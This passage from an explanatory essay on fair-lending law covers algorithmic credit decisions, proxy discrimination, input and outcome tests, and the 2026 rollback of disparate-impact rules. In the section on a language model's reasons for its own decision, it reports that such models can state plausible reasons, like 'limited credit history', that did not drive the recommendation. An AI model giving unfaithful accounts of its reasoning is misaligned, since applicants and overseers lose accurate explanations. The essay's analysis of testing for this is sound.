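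The law doesn't require prose, so a lender can avoid language model errors by attaching a fixed, tested sentence to each factor and inserting the recorded value.

### Reasons a language model gives for its own decision

In that experiment, a separate model made the prediction, and the researchers had a list of the reasons for that prediction to check against. A's lender might instead give a language model the credit file, the bank data and the web pages, and ask for a recommendation with reasons. Suppose the model recommends refusal and gives "limited credit history" as the reason.

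The lender should not assume that the model's stated reason is accurate. The model writes it the same way it writes any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next, and this does not guarantee that the reason matches what led to the recommendation. "Limited credit history" is a common reason for refusing a loan, so the model may well write it whether or not it affected the recommendation. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that models wrote plausible falsehoods even when the prompt contained the correct answer.

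But if a loan officer read only the model's memo and agreed with it, the lender could reasonably argue that the memo's reasons are the officer's reasons. Regulation B treats any method other than a statistically sound scoring system as judgmental, which probably includes a language model's recommendation. The commentary requires the reasons for a judgmental decision to relate to the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision." Loan officers can also be wrong about their own motives, and the law has always accepted their reasons.

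Under that argument, a lender could make an unchecked statement accurate by having somebody sign it. The separate requirement that reasons accurately describe the factors considered also applies to judgmental decisions, and the officer never considered the web pages. The comparison with people also works against the lender. A court can question a loan officer, as one questioned GMAC's staff in Fischl's case, but nobody can rerun the officer's decision with one fact changed, as the lender can with a model.

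Suppose the model recommends refusal in 90 of 100 runs on A's full record. With a longer credit history in the file, it still recommends refusal in 88. With the bankruptcy sentence deleted from the web pages, it does so in 15. The bankruptcy was a principal reason, and the stated reason, a short credit history, probably was not. The test needs many runs because a language model's answers can vary. The test can also miss a factor that appears twice, because if two pages mention the bankruptcy, deleting the sentence from one may change nothing.

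A lender can also limit the language model to filling in a short form, which might record whether the pages mention a bankruptcy, whose it is and where the page is. A scorecard could then make the decision from the form. The reasons would come from the scorecard by subtraction, and A's notice could read "bankruptcy, reported on a public web page." The model might still attribute a stranger's bankruptcy to A, but A could see the mistake and object. The lender would lose anything else the model might have inferred from the pages, some of which might have predicted default.

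## Checking the inputs for discrimination

A's refusal notice may list the factors that counted without showing whether any of them stood in for A's race or sex. A reviewer looking for disparate treatment, meaning decisions based on a protected characteristic, starts with the inputs. Regulation B forbids a lender to "take a prohibited basis into account" in any system for judging creditworthiness. This generally holds even if using the characteristic would make the system more accurate. For example, a lender could not give married applicants extra points for being married, even if they defaulted less often than single ones.

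The rule is hard to enforce when a person makes the decision. A mortgage broker who meets a borrower usually has some idea of the borrower's race, and nobody can prove that it played no part in the price. *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) describes lawsuits from around 2008 over brokers who could add to a lender's base rate. Black and Hispanic borrowers had paid more. The courts could not examine the brokers' reasoning, so the cases focused on the lender's policy of giving brokers discretion.

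Software makes the rule easier to check, because a developer can leave race out of the data and show that it is missing. A stricter reviewer would remove proxies as well, or approve a short list of variables and exclude everything else. The three procedures would treat A's inputs roughly as follows:

| Input | Remove protected traits | Also remove obvious proxies | Allow only traditional variables |
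|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Credit bureau file | Keep | Keep, though much of it correlates with race | Keep |
| (b) Bank transactions | Remove the label "public assistance" | Also remove donations to churches | Keep income, remove most of the rest |
| (c) Device and hour | Keep | Probably keep | Remove |
| (d) College | Keep | Remove if the college admits only women | Remove |
| (e) Web search summary | Delete mentions of race, sex or religion | No fixed variables to remove | Remove |

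### Removing the protected characteristic

In the simplest procedure, the developer deletes race, sex and the other listed traits before training the model, so any two applicants who differ only in those traits get the same score. In 2019, a man complained that the limit on his Apple credit card was twenty times his wife's. Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner on the card, relied on this procedure in its defense, replying that its algorithms "do not know your gender". The complaint did not prove that the card discriminated, but the reply did not rule it out, because other data can reveal a person's gender.

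Gillis measured how much other data reveal about a borrower's age and marital status, using a hypothetical lender with data from a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston survey of mortgage applications made in 1990. The survey covered about 3,000 applications, with around 40 variables on each borrower and loan. Without the age variable, a model could predict whether an applicant was above or below the Boston area's median age with an AUC of 0.84, where guessing would score 0.5. For marital status, the AUC was 0.90. Lenders have long used most of these variables, so purchase histories or device data would probably reveal more.

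Those two results rest on real records of age and marital status. Gillis's findings about default are weaker evidence, because the survey does not record who later defaulted. Gillis fitted a model to the lenders' approvals and refusals, leaving out race, and treated applicants who resembled the refused ones as more likely to default. Gillis then scaled the risks so that the overall default rate matched that of real mortgages. If Boston lenders discriminated in 1990, the simulation treats some of that discrimination as default risk. It can show how a procedure behaves, but it can't estimate the gaps between real borrowers.

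A model's ability to recover age also doesn't prove that a lender's default model uses it. Gillis argues that this depends on why the trait predicts default. Race may predict default because it correlates with wealth, which lenders often cannot observe. A lender with good data on wealth therefore has less to gain from inferring an applicant's race. Age may matter directly, since an older borrower is less likely to live long enough to repay the loan. A model trained on shopping records would then gain accuracy from any purchases that reveal age, and more data would only improve its estimate of age.

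Removing a protected trait can also widen the gap between groups. Gillis shows this with a made-up example, separate from the mortgage simulation, in which colleges discriminate against minority applicants. The following numbers illustrate the same point. Groups 1 and 2 each have 100 people, and half of each group has high ability. High-ability people default 2% of the time and everyone else 10%, so the true default rate is 6% in both groups. Colleges admit only high-ability people, 40 from group 1 and 20 from group 2. The lender can see who went to college but not who has high ability.

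| Model | Predicted default, college | Predicted default, no college | Average for group 1 | Average for group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without group membership | 2% | 7.7% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| With group membership | 2% | 8.7% in group 1, 7.0% in group 2 | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The model without group membership overstates the risk of group 2, because many high-ability people in that group have no degree through no fault of their own. Including group membership corrects this, but the model then weighs a missing degree differently depending on a person's group. If the groups are races, this is probably illegal disparate treatment, though Gillis notes that several scholars think the law may be more flexible.

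Age is a partial exception. Regulation B lets a statistically sound scoring system use age as long as it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. Gillis doubts that a lender could ever show that a machine-learning model meets this condition, because such a model assigns no fixed number of points to age.

A lender can pass a check of its inputs and still discriminate. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) describes auditors who adjust for every risk variable a lender used and correctly find that race and gender had no further effect. The lender's risk estimates may still be systematically wrong for some groups. The paper calls this an algorithmic variant of redlining, the refusal to lend in minority neighborhoods.

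### Removing proxies

Removing the variables that reveal a protected trait works when one variable carries most of the information about it, as attendance at a women's college does for sex, but it fails when many variables each carry a little.

Suppose that two groups are of equal size and the lender's data contain five signals, such as a brand of phone or a favorite shop. Each signal appears in the records of 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. Within each group, having one signal makes no difference to the chance of having another. Before seeing any signal, the odds that an applicant belongs to group 1 are 1 to 1, and each signal found doubles them:

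| Signals found | Odds of group 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Four | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Five | 32 to 1 | 97% |

If a reviewer deletes one of the five signals, the probability that an applicant who had all five belongs to the group falls only from 97% to 94%. The reviewer might not delete any of them, because each has a correlation of just 0.22 with group membership. A rule that removed variables with a correlation above 0.5 would keep all five.

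Only about 1% of group 1 has all five signals, so this applicant is unusual. But lenders have many more than five variables. With fifty such signals, a typical member of group 1 has twenty. Each of the thirty missing signals multiplies the odds by 60% ÷ 80%, or three quarters, which brings them to about 187 to 1. If the reviewer deletes ten signals, a typical member has sixteen of the remaining forty, and the odds are still about 66 to 1. Real signals overlap, so real odds would rise more slowly, but deleting a few variables would still leave most of the information in place.

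Gillis found much the same in the mortgage simulation. When the hypothetical lender dropped race and the ten variables most correlated with it, the gap between the median predicted risks of white and minority borrowers narrowed but did not close. It narrowed partly because a model with fewer variables predicts more similar risks for all borrowers. Gillis and Spiess had earlier run a version with separate results for white, Black and Hispanic borrowers. Dropping race alone changed little, and dropping the ten variables as well still left gaps. Because they had built the simulation so that race had no direct effect on default, the remaining gaps came from other differences between the groups.

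Intuition is also a poor guide to which variables are proxies. Zip code is the standard example of a proxy for race. Gillis compared how well a model could identify Black borrowers from census areas that approximate zip codes and from ordinary loan variables, and concluded that the loan variables did better. The article's figures are inconsistent, however, because its text gives a higher AUC for the zip code areas (0.86) than for the loan variables (0.79). Either way, a lender that deleted zip codes would still hold data that predict race fairly well.

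A reviewer also needs a definition of a proxy. One definition covers any variable that correlates highly with a protected trait. Excluding all such variables would remove much of traditional credit scoring, since income and credit history correlate with race. Another definition covers variables that help predict repayment only because they reveal the trait. Almost no variable meets that condition. Even a zip code gives some information about local house prices, which affect mortgage default.

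Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, offer a narrower definition, which Gillis quotes. A neutral practice that harms a protected group is proxy discrimination only if it is useful to the decision maker partly because it harms the group. They write mainly about insurance. A health insurer that is barred from using genetic information has reason to want it, because genes affect the cost of care, so a model will rely on data that stand in for it. They distinguish this from cases in which the protected trait predicts the outcome only because it stands in for a missing variable that the company could in principle collect.

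Their distinction affects the remedy. If race matters to a model only because the lender lacks data on wealth, the lender can collect better data on wealth. More data will not help if the trait itself causes the cost. The definition also suggests a check on A's college. The reviewer trains a model that includes each applicant's sex and sees whether the college still improves its predictions. If it does not, the college was useful because it revealed sex. But this test requires knowing each borrower's sex, and Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about such traits outside mortgages.

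In a 2016 article on credit scoring that Gillis discusses, Hurley and Adebayo proposed a model bill that would stop credit scores from giving weight to data points "or combinations of data points" that correlate highly with race, sex and similar traits. Their wording would cover the five signals, but a reviewer could not check every combination, because the 2,304 features that A's lender computed from bank transactions form about 2.7 million pairs and some 540 trillion sets of five. The reviewer could instead train a model to predict race from all the features together, as Gillis did with the mortgage data. Almost every lender's data would fail this test, and the bill would not tell the lender what to remove.

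The April 2026 change to Regulation B has made it less urgent for lenders to search for proxies, because a proxy now counts as discrimination only if there was discriminatory intent behind it. A lender has a good defense if its model combined five weak signals into a proxy without anybody noticing, but a weaker one if it tested for this, found it and kept the model. This gives lenders a reason not to test.

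### Allowing only approved variables

A regulator or a lender can exclude variables by default and allow only those that somebody has approved. Prince and Schwarcz suggested this for insurance. They also suggested requiring companies to show a causal link between each variable and the outcome.

An approved list is easy to check, and it would have excluded A's device, hour and web search without any debate about proxies. But it doesn't remove protected traits from the data, because traditional variables also reveal them. It also reduces accuracy. Gillis compared a model that used every variable except race with one that used only income, debt-to-income ratio and loan terms. The second model ranked borrowers less accurately, and its predictions bunched around the average. The defaults were simulated, so the comparison shows the direction of the effect but not its size in practice.

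Studies with real defaults suggest that how much extra data helps depends on the borrower. Bank data added little for the people in Zhao and Cochran's study, who already had credit scores, while the German furniture shop's website data also predicted defaults for customers without a score. An approved list of inputs would therefore matter most to applicants with thin credit files. The CFPB reported in 2019 that an online lender's model using unconventional data approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower.

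Gillis distinguishes two ways an input can disadvantage a group, and an approved list handles only one of them sensibly. A woman's income may be lower because employers discriminate, but the figure is correct and more data will not change it. A credit score may understate how reliable a tenant is because it counts mortgage payments but not rent, which more data can fix. If A has paid rent on time for ten years, the proof is in A's bank transactions, which a list of traditional variables would exclude.

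Somebody also has to decide which inputs belong on the list. Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace, finance and law scholars at Berkeley, once suggested choosing them with an economic model of repayment that contains a borrower's debts, cost of borrowing, income, wealth and regular expenses. Gillis replied that nobody knows the true model. For example, research on small loans in developing countries suggests that people default less when they repay in public, because their reputation is at stake.

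### The Input Accountability Test

The same four scholars later proposed the Input Accountability Test, a statistical way to judge each input. The test is the strongest answer to the claim that reviewing inputs is futile. They set it out in *Algorithmic Accountability*, a draft of *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*.

The test comes from case law on Title VII, the employment statute. Under the framework that began with *Griggs*, workers first show that a hiring practice harms a protected group more than others. The employer must then show that the practice is consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the workers can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally valid practice that would have done less harm. The framework is for disparate impact claims, but Bartlett and colleagues use its second step to review inputs.

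Bartlett and colleagues rely on *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 Supreme Court decision. A prison system wanted guards who were strong enough for the job but could not observe applicants' strength, so it set a minimum height and weight, which ruled out many women. The Court accepted that strength could be a business necessity, but the prison had no evidence of how height and weight related to the strength that the job required. They conclude that an employer has to answer two questions: whether the quality it wants is legitimate, and whether the stand-in for that quality penalizes members of a protected group who actually have it.

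They apply the same reasoning to redlining. A lender may refuse people who are poor credit risks, but refusing a whole minority neighborhood also turns away the residents who would repay.

Their test has three steps:

1. The reviewer confirms that the target, the quality that the model tries to predict, is a legitimate business need.
2. The reviewer uses the training data to split each input into a part that the target explains and a leftover part, the error.
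3. The reviewer checks whether the error is correlated with a protected characteristic. If it is, the input has to go.

The second step can take the form of a simple regression:

$$x_i = \alpha + \beta y_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *x* is person *i*'s value for the input, *y* is their value for the target, *α* and *β* are numbers that the regression estimates, and *ε* is the error. Suppose that the prison had measured the strength of four applicants on a scale of 0 to 100:

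| Applicant | Strength | Height in inches | Height the regression predicts from strength | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 50 | 62 | 65 | −3 |
| Woman 2 | 70 | 64 | 67 | −3 |
| Man 1 | 50 | 68 | 65 | +3 |
| Man 2 | 70 | 70 | 67 | +3 |

Both women have negative errors and both men have positive ones, so height fails the check. If the job requires a strength of 60 and the prison sets a minimum height of 66 inches, it rejects Woman 2, who is strong enough, and accepts Man 1, who is not. If the prison instead used a lifting test on which the four scored 48, 72, 52 and 68, the errors would be −2, +2, +2 and −2. These average zero for each sex, so the lifting test would pass the check. It would also pass if fewer women than men reached a strength of 60, because the check allows differences that the target explains.

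This rule is better than a limit on correlation. It excludes a variable because the variable penalizes qualified people. It would also catch the five weak signals. If they have nothing to do with repayment, all their variation is error, and even a correlation of 0.22 is easy to detect in a large dataset. The rule also avoids adjusting scores by race, which Bartlett and colleagues think courts are unlikely to accept.

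Too many inputs may fail the test. Gillis argues that even traditional credit variables probably would, which could end individual pricing of credit. Income, for example, could fail because the target in lending is usually a yes-or-no fact, whether the borrower defaulted. Suppose that borrowers who repaid earned $60,000 on average and those who defaulted earned $50,000, while individual incomes ranged from $20,000 to $200,000. Default then explains very little of the variation in income, and the rest is error. If Black borrowers who repaid earned less than white borrowers who repaid, that error correlates with race, so income fails the test.

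Bartlett and colleagues could reply that using income does penalize Black borrowers who would have repaid, the same harm they find in *Dothard*. But a lender barred from looking at income can hardly judge whether anyone can afford a loan. The test would be less strict if the reviewer knew each person's true probability of repaying, because income tracks that probability more closely than it tracks whether the person repaid. But nobody observes that probability, and lenders learn about default only from the people they approved.

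Bartlett and colleagues discuss several of these difficulties, including badly measured targets. They cite a health insurer's algorithm that gave hospitals estimates of how sick patients were, based on the cost of their past care. Black patients had historically cost less than white patients with the same illness, so the algorithm led to worse care for them. An input can pass the test against a target like that and still do harm. Another difficulty is that almost any correlation becomes statistically significant in a very large dataset, so a reviewer needs some other standard for deciding which correlations are too small to matter.

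They also list interactions between inputs as a challenge. Shopping at a certain store and renting a home might each be equally common in two groups, while doing both is common in only one. Each input could pass a check on its own, but a machine-learning model could still use the pair to tell the groups apart.

### HUD's proposal to defend a model input by input

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) nearly wrote an input-by-input review into federal rules. On 19 August 2019 it proposed rules for disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, with defenses specifically for algorithms. HUD suggested that a lender could "break down the model piece-by-piece" and show that no factor could have caused the disparity. The proposed text would have let the lender defeat a claim by showing that no factor relied in any material part on substitutes or close proxies for protected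 traits, and that the model predicted risk or served another valid objective.

The defense would have worked well for a scorecard in which each of a dozen variables adds its own points, but badly for the models it was meant to cover. A lender whose model used the five signals could truthfully show that each one only weakly predicted group membership. In Shanklin and colleagues' example of a refusal, neither a short credit history nor high utilization added to the applicant's risk alone, but together they added a great deal. A lender that checked them one at a time would have found no cause for the refusal.

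Scholars on both sides of the debate over testing inputs rejected the proposal. Gillis, who wants regulators to test outcomes, called it confused and contradictory. Bartlett and colleagues, who want regulators to test inputs, objected that it is not enough for an input to predict risk. The prison in *Dothard* might well have shown that taller applicants were stronger on average, but its height rule would still have excluded women who were strong enough for the job.

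HUD left the sections on algorithms out of its final rule, published on 24 September 2020. It wrote that it expected "further development in the law" on algorithms. It had not replaced those sections with other guidance when Gillis's article appeared in 2022.

### Protected traits in text

All of these procedures assume that the inputs are variables, with a value for each applicant. The web search summary in A's case is a paragraph, so it has no column for sex that a developer could delete.

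A lender could ask the language model to ignore protected traits, but the instruction might not work. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o mini mentioned students' health even though the prompt stated that the prediction had not used it. The experiment tested explanations, not decisions, but it is enough reason not to treat an instruction as proof that a model ignored the information.

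Deleting words is more reliable, but it has the same problem as deleting variables. Suppose the lender removes A's first name, every "she" and the mention of a wedding. The summary may still say that A played softball, belonged to a sorority and volunteered at a girls' school. The lender can measure how much the edited summaries still reveal by asking a second model to guess the sex of 100 applicants from them. If it guesses 88 correctly, the editing has not removed the information about sex.

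Accurately guessing A's sex from the text shows only that the text contains that information, as with age in the Boston data. To find out whether the model uses it, the lender has to change the text and run the decision again. It might replace "softball" with "baseball" and "sorority" with "fraternity", keep A's finances the same, and compare the recommendations over many runs. If refusals rise from 40 in 100 to 60 in 100, the model is treating men and women with the same finances differently, which is strong evidence of disparate treatment even though no input was labeled "sex". The test can't detect the effect of details the lender didn't think to change.

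If the language model only fills in a short form, the lender can apply the Input Accountability Test to each field. A field that records whether the search found a bankruptcy could fail, even though it looks like an ordinary credit variable and not a proxy. A search by name is more likely to return a stranger's bankruptcy for people with common surnames, and in some ethnic groups a few surnames are very common. Suppose the search wrongly reports a bankruptcy for 6% of applicants in such a group and 2% of everybody else. The error then correlates with national origin, and the field fails the test. The lender could keep the field if it first matched each bankruptcy to the applicant's address, which would also have prevented A's refusal.

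## Checking the outcomes for discrimination

A lender can review every input and still refuse one group far more often than another. The legal test of disparate impact starts from that gap. It should work better than a review of variables when lenders use data the law does not list, because approvals and refusals can be counted the same way whether the decision used a credit file or a web search.

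### The three steps

The three steps from employment law, which the National Women's Law Center (2026) summarizes, work the same way for a loan. The applicants first show a gap between groups, and the lender then shows a business need for the practice. The applicants can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that serves that need about as well with a smaller gap.

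Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to A's lender, which approves 400 from group 1 and 290 from group 2. The approval rates are 40% and 29%, so group 2's rate is 72.5% of group 1's. Under the four-fifths rule in federal hiring guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is evidence of disparate impact. The lender would have had to approve 320 people from group 2 to reach 80%.

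The ratio is a rough guide. If each group had only 20 applicants and the lender approved 8 and 6, the ratio would be 0.75, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. With 1,000 in each group, the gap of 11 percentage points is about five times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The ratio can also miss a large gap. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 90% of the other passes with a ratio of 0.92, although it refuses the second group five times as often. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, issued in August 2026, lists the four-fifths rule among several "suspect methodologies".

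### A gap needs a cause

The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. A Texas nonprofit had sued, claiming that the state placed too much subsidized housing in Black inner-city neighborhoods and too little in white suburbs. But the Court also held that a claim based on a statistical gap fails if the plaintiff cannot identify a policy that caused it. The nonprofit lost in the trial court in 2016 because it had challenged how officials used their discretion without identifying a specific policy.

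This requirement makes the test depend on inputs again. If a scorecard gives points for the college an applicant attended, the applicants can name that variable as the policy. But a model with a hundred features may have no single feature that causes the gap, because the gap can come from how the features interact, as Swisher points out in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*. Applicants also rarely know what the features are.

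Applicants could instead treat the whole model as the policy. In employment cases, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 allows this when the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis. The Fair Housing Act and ECOA contain no such provision, but a court could reasonably reach the same result. A lender that runs every application through one model has adopted a policy, unlike Texas officials who decided case by case.

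The applicants then face the difficulty at the later steps. The lender can justify the whole model by showing that it predicts default, which nearly any trained model does. The applicants must then propose a different model without the lender's data or software. If they can name one input, however, the alternative may be as simple as leaving it out.

### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Suppose somebody finds an alternative model, and the lender tests both models on the same 2,000 applicants. The lender earns $500 on each loan the borrower repays and loses $5,000 on each default.

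| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approved from group 1 | 400 | 390 |
| Approved from group 2 | 290 | 325 |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.725 | 0.83 |
| Total loans | 690 | 715 |
| Defaults | 30 | 33 |
| Profit | $180,000 | $176,000 |

The alternative meets the four-fifths benchmark and makes 25 more loans, but earns about 2% less. Whether the lender has to adopt it depends on the wording of the test. Until 2026, the test in the official commentary on Regulation B was whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by a less disparate practice, and a court could have decided that earning 2% less was reasonable. The FTC's statement quotes a stricter version from a Justice Department opinion on employment, under which an alternative must achieve the goal "just as well". Read literally, the stricter version rules out any alternative that costs the lender anything.

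The strict version depends on numbers that the lender cannot measure precisely. With 32 defaults instead of 33, the alternative would earn $181,500, more than the current model. A difference of one default could easily be due to chance, even though the two models share most of their borrowers.

A court could treat two models as equally good whenever chance could explain the difference between them. That would be fair in this example, but the rule would be very lenient toward alternatives when a lender has few loans and very strict when it has millions, because even a trivial difference could then be distinguished from chance. A workable rule also needs a limit on how much money or accuracy a lender could lose by switching models, and no federal statute sets one. The law firm Relman Colfax, which monitored the online lender Upstart's model for fairness, ended that work in 2024 still disagreeing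 with the company about how much less accurate an alternative could be.

### Testing outcomes before a model goes into use

Gillis, who argues that reviewing inputs is futile, proposes that regulators test a pricing model's outcomes before the lender uses it. The regulator would apply the model to a fixed set of borrowers whose protected characteristics it knows. It could then check whether borrowers who are alike in the respects that matter get similar prices, and whether the model widens or narrows the gaps that existed under earlier lending methods.

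Using a fixed set of borrowers makes lenders comparable and prevents a lender from looking fair just because it discouraged most minority borrowers from applying. The regulator does not have to decide which variables are proxies, so the five weak signals that together reveal a person's group would cause it no difficulty.

But for the first comparison, the regulator still has to list the characteristics that make two borrowers alike, and it will get a different answer if it counts only income than if it counts both income and wealth. Because the list covers what ought to matter, not what the lender may use, it doesn't go out of date whenever a lender finds a new kind of data.

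Unenumerated data create a more practical problem. A regulator's file might contain each borrower's income, debts and repayment history, but not the hour of an application or the web pages that a search would return. A's lender could not run its model on that file. The regulator could use the lender's own past applicants instead, but then it would no longer be testing every lender on the same population, which is what makes the test attractive.

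Testing outcomes for discrimination requires knowing which group each person belongs to, but Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking outside mortgage lending. Agencies have therefore estimated race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname and address. Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black, and that Black people are three times as likely as others to live in a certain neighborhood. The method gives a person with that name and address odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% probability, of being Black.

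The FTC calls such methods "dodgy" and cites criticism of their error rates for minorities. Errors can hide discrimination as well as exaggerate it. If the method assigned a random 20% of each group in the example to the wrong group, the measured approval rates would be 37.8% and 31.2%, the ratio would rise from 0.725 to 0.83, and the lender would appear to pass. If the errors instead depend on where people live, and the lender refuses more people of every race from poor neighborhoods, the method can overstate the gap.

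**Quotas.** Critics also object that the safest way for a lender to respond to an outcome test is to adjust its decisions until the groups have equal results. In its statement, the FTC argues that disparate impact liability all but requires this, and quotes Justice Scalia, who wrote in 2009 that the doctrine makes employers make decisions because of their racial outcomes. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a suit against the CFPB, replies that the agency found no example of racial balancing in five decades of fair lending practice. It gives two examples of changes lenders did make, to how they treat non-taxable income and criminal records. It also argues that removing an unjustified barrier helps all borrowers, because lending to one person does not require refusing another.

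The reply is right about barriers of that kind, but it does not apply to every alternative model. In the table above, ten fewer people from group 1 get loans. The lender would score everybody by the same formula, which is far from a quota, but it would have chosen that formula partly for its effect on the two groups. Courts have not settled how far a lender may go in considering that effect.

Swisher proposes a different measure of the whole system, mutual information, which is the amount that one fact reveals about another. A classification would be presumptively discriminatory if it revealed too much about a protected characteristic. This avoids the search for a single feature that causes the discrimination, but the threshold would be hard to choose. In the example, where the groups are equal in size, learning a person's race would take one bit of information, and the lender's decision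 reveals about 0.01 of a bit. A limit high enough to seem natural would miss a gap that clearly fails the four-fifths rule.

### SafeRent, Workday and Earnest

The three best-known recent disputes show that a case is much easier when someone can name an input that was used or left out. *Louis v. SafeRent* concerned scores that landlords used to screen tenants. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, was turned down for an apartment in 2021 because of her SafeRent score, although she had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would have paid much of the rent. The suit, filed in 2022, alleged that the scores harmed Black and Hispanic applicants by relying on credit history and leaving out vouchers. In 2023 the judge let the Fair Housing Act claims against SafeRent proceed, even though landlords made the final decisions.

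The case ended in November 2024 with a settlement of about $2.3 million, in which SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless outside experts had validated the score. The alleged fault was partly that the score left out the voucher, so a reviewer who checked each variable in the score for proxies would have missed it.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs object to the software as a whole. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that use Workday's screening tools. All of them rejected him, sometimes by email at two in the morning. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination in 2024 but let his disparate impact claims continue. In 2025 it allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join.

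The latest major ruling came on 22 June 2026, after three more plaintiffs joined. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Judge Rita Lin let the claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed. Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, so the law could apply to what it did there, even for applicants who live elsewhere. The judge also held that Workday's liability does not depend on whether its customers broke the law.

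Plaintiff Jill Hughes alleges that hiring software can treat medical leave, or employment gaps that fit a pattern of treatment and recovery, as signs of illness. The judge let that proxy theory stay in the case. She dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had no permission to add it, so the ruling doesn't show whether that claim had merit. Nobody has yet proved that Workday's tools discriminate. The plaintiffs will have to show that the tools caused a gap in outcomes, using data that Workday and its customers hold.

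Massachusetts had a much more specific complaint against the student lender Earnest. Besides the inaccurate refusal notices, the Attorney General alleged that Earnest's use of a college's average loan default rate penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more than white ones, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. Earnest denied this too when it settled in 2025. The default rate was one named variable, so the obvious alternative was to leave it out and rely on the applicant's own record.

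### Credit law since April 2026

The Earnest settlement may be one of the last of its kind to have a secure basis in federal credit law. The CFPB's rule removing the effects test from Regulation B, issued on 22 April 2026, took effect on 21 July. The regulation now states that ECOA provides no such test, which leaves only disparate treatment and the intentional use of proxies as grounds for a claim.

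The CFPB was following an April 2025 executive order that directed agencies to stop using disparate impact wherever they could. The FTC, which also enforces ECOA against some lenders, announced in August 2026 that it would no longer bring disparate impact claims in any context. It will still pursue intentional discrimination under ECOA. Its statement does not bind the public or the courts.

Two suits seek to overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the earlier one in the federal court in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026, together with the nonprofit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. The companies help lenders test for discrimination and say they have lost work because of the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027, so the rule will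 apply until at least then.

The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Both suits also challenge the parts of the rule that narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict lending programs for disadvantaged groups.

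### Two readings of the same words

ECOA forbids a lender to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex or another listed characteristic. *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), an opinion that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote for the FTC, argues that discriminating against people on the basis of a characteristic means treating them worse because of that characteristic, which a lender cannot do without being aware of it.

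The opinion then applies the test from *Inclusive Communities*, under which a discrimination statute covers unintended effects if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to motives. The Fair Housing Act meets this test because it forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, and Title VII meets it because it covers acts that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee. ECOA has no similar clause.

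The same office had informally advised the CFPB in 2018 that reading ECOA to include disparate impact was reasonable. It attributes the change to *Loper Bright*, after which a reasonable reading by an agency is no longer enough.

The National Fair Housing Alliance bases its answer mainly on history. The Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs* when it described the barriers that Title VII forbids, and a Senate report on the 1976 amendments to ECOA cited *Griggs*. Congress had earlier deleted words from the draft of ECOA that would have suggested that discrimination had to be intentional, and bills to require intent failed in 1995 and 1997. The Federal Reserve wrote the effects test into Regulation B in 1977, and eight federal agencies endorsed it in 1994.

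The government has the better textual argument. The phrase in *Griggs* is the Court's own description, whereas later decisions relied on Title VII's wording about adverse effects. The FTC quotes a scholar who supports disparate impact under ECOA but concedes that the *Inclusive Communities* analysis does not support it.

The government's answer on history is weaker. The FTC argues that the key words date from 1974, so a 1976 report is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant. But the 1974 act covered only sex and marital status. Congress added race, religion and national origin in 1976, and its committee reports that year discussed the effects test, so the 1976 Congress's expectations should count for more in a claim about race. A court that considers only the text may never reach that point. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the majority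 may well side with the government.

### Where the effects test still applies

The test that governs A's loan depends on what the money is for. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans secured by a home, as well as loans to improve or maintain one, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. A personal loan for a new roof therefore falls under the effects test, while the same loan for a used car does not. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but a repeal would leave the Supreme Court's decision in place. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the plaintiffs suing the CFPB object to the burden on lenders, who now need separate compliance rules for mortgages and other loans.

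| Decision about A | Does federal law reach effects without intent? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Car loan, credit card, most personal loans | Not under Regulation B | Applicants can still ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA |
| Mortgage or home repair loan | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act | HUD has proposed to repeal its regulation |
| Job | Yes, under Title VII | The Justice Department considers the hiring agency's guidelines unconstitutional |

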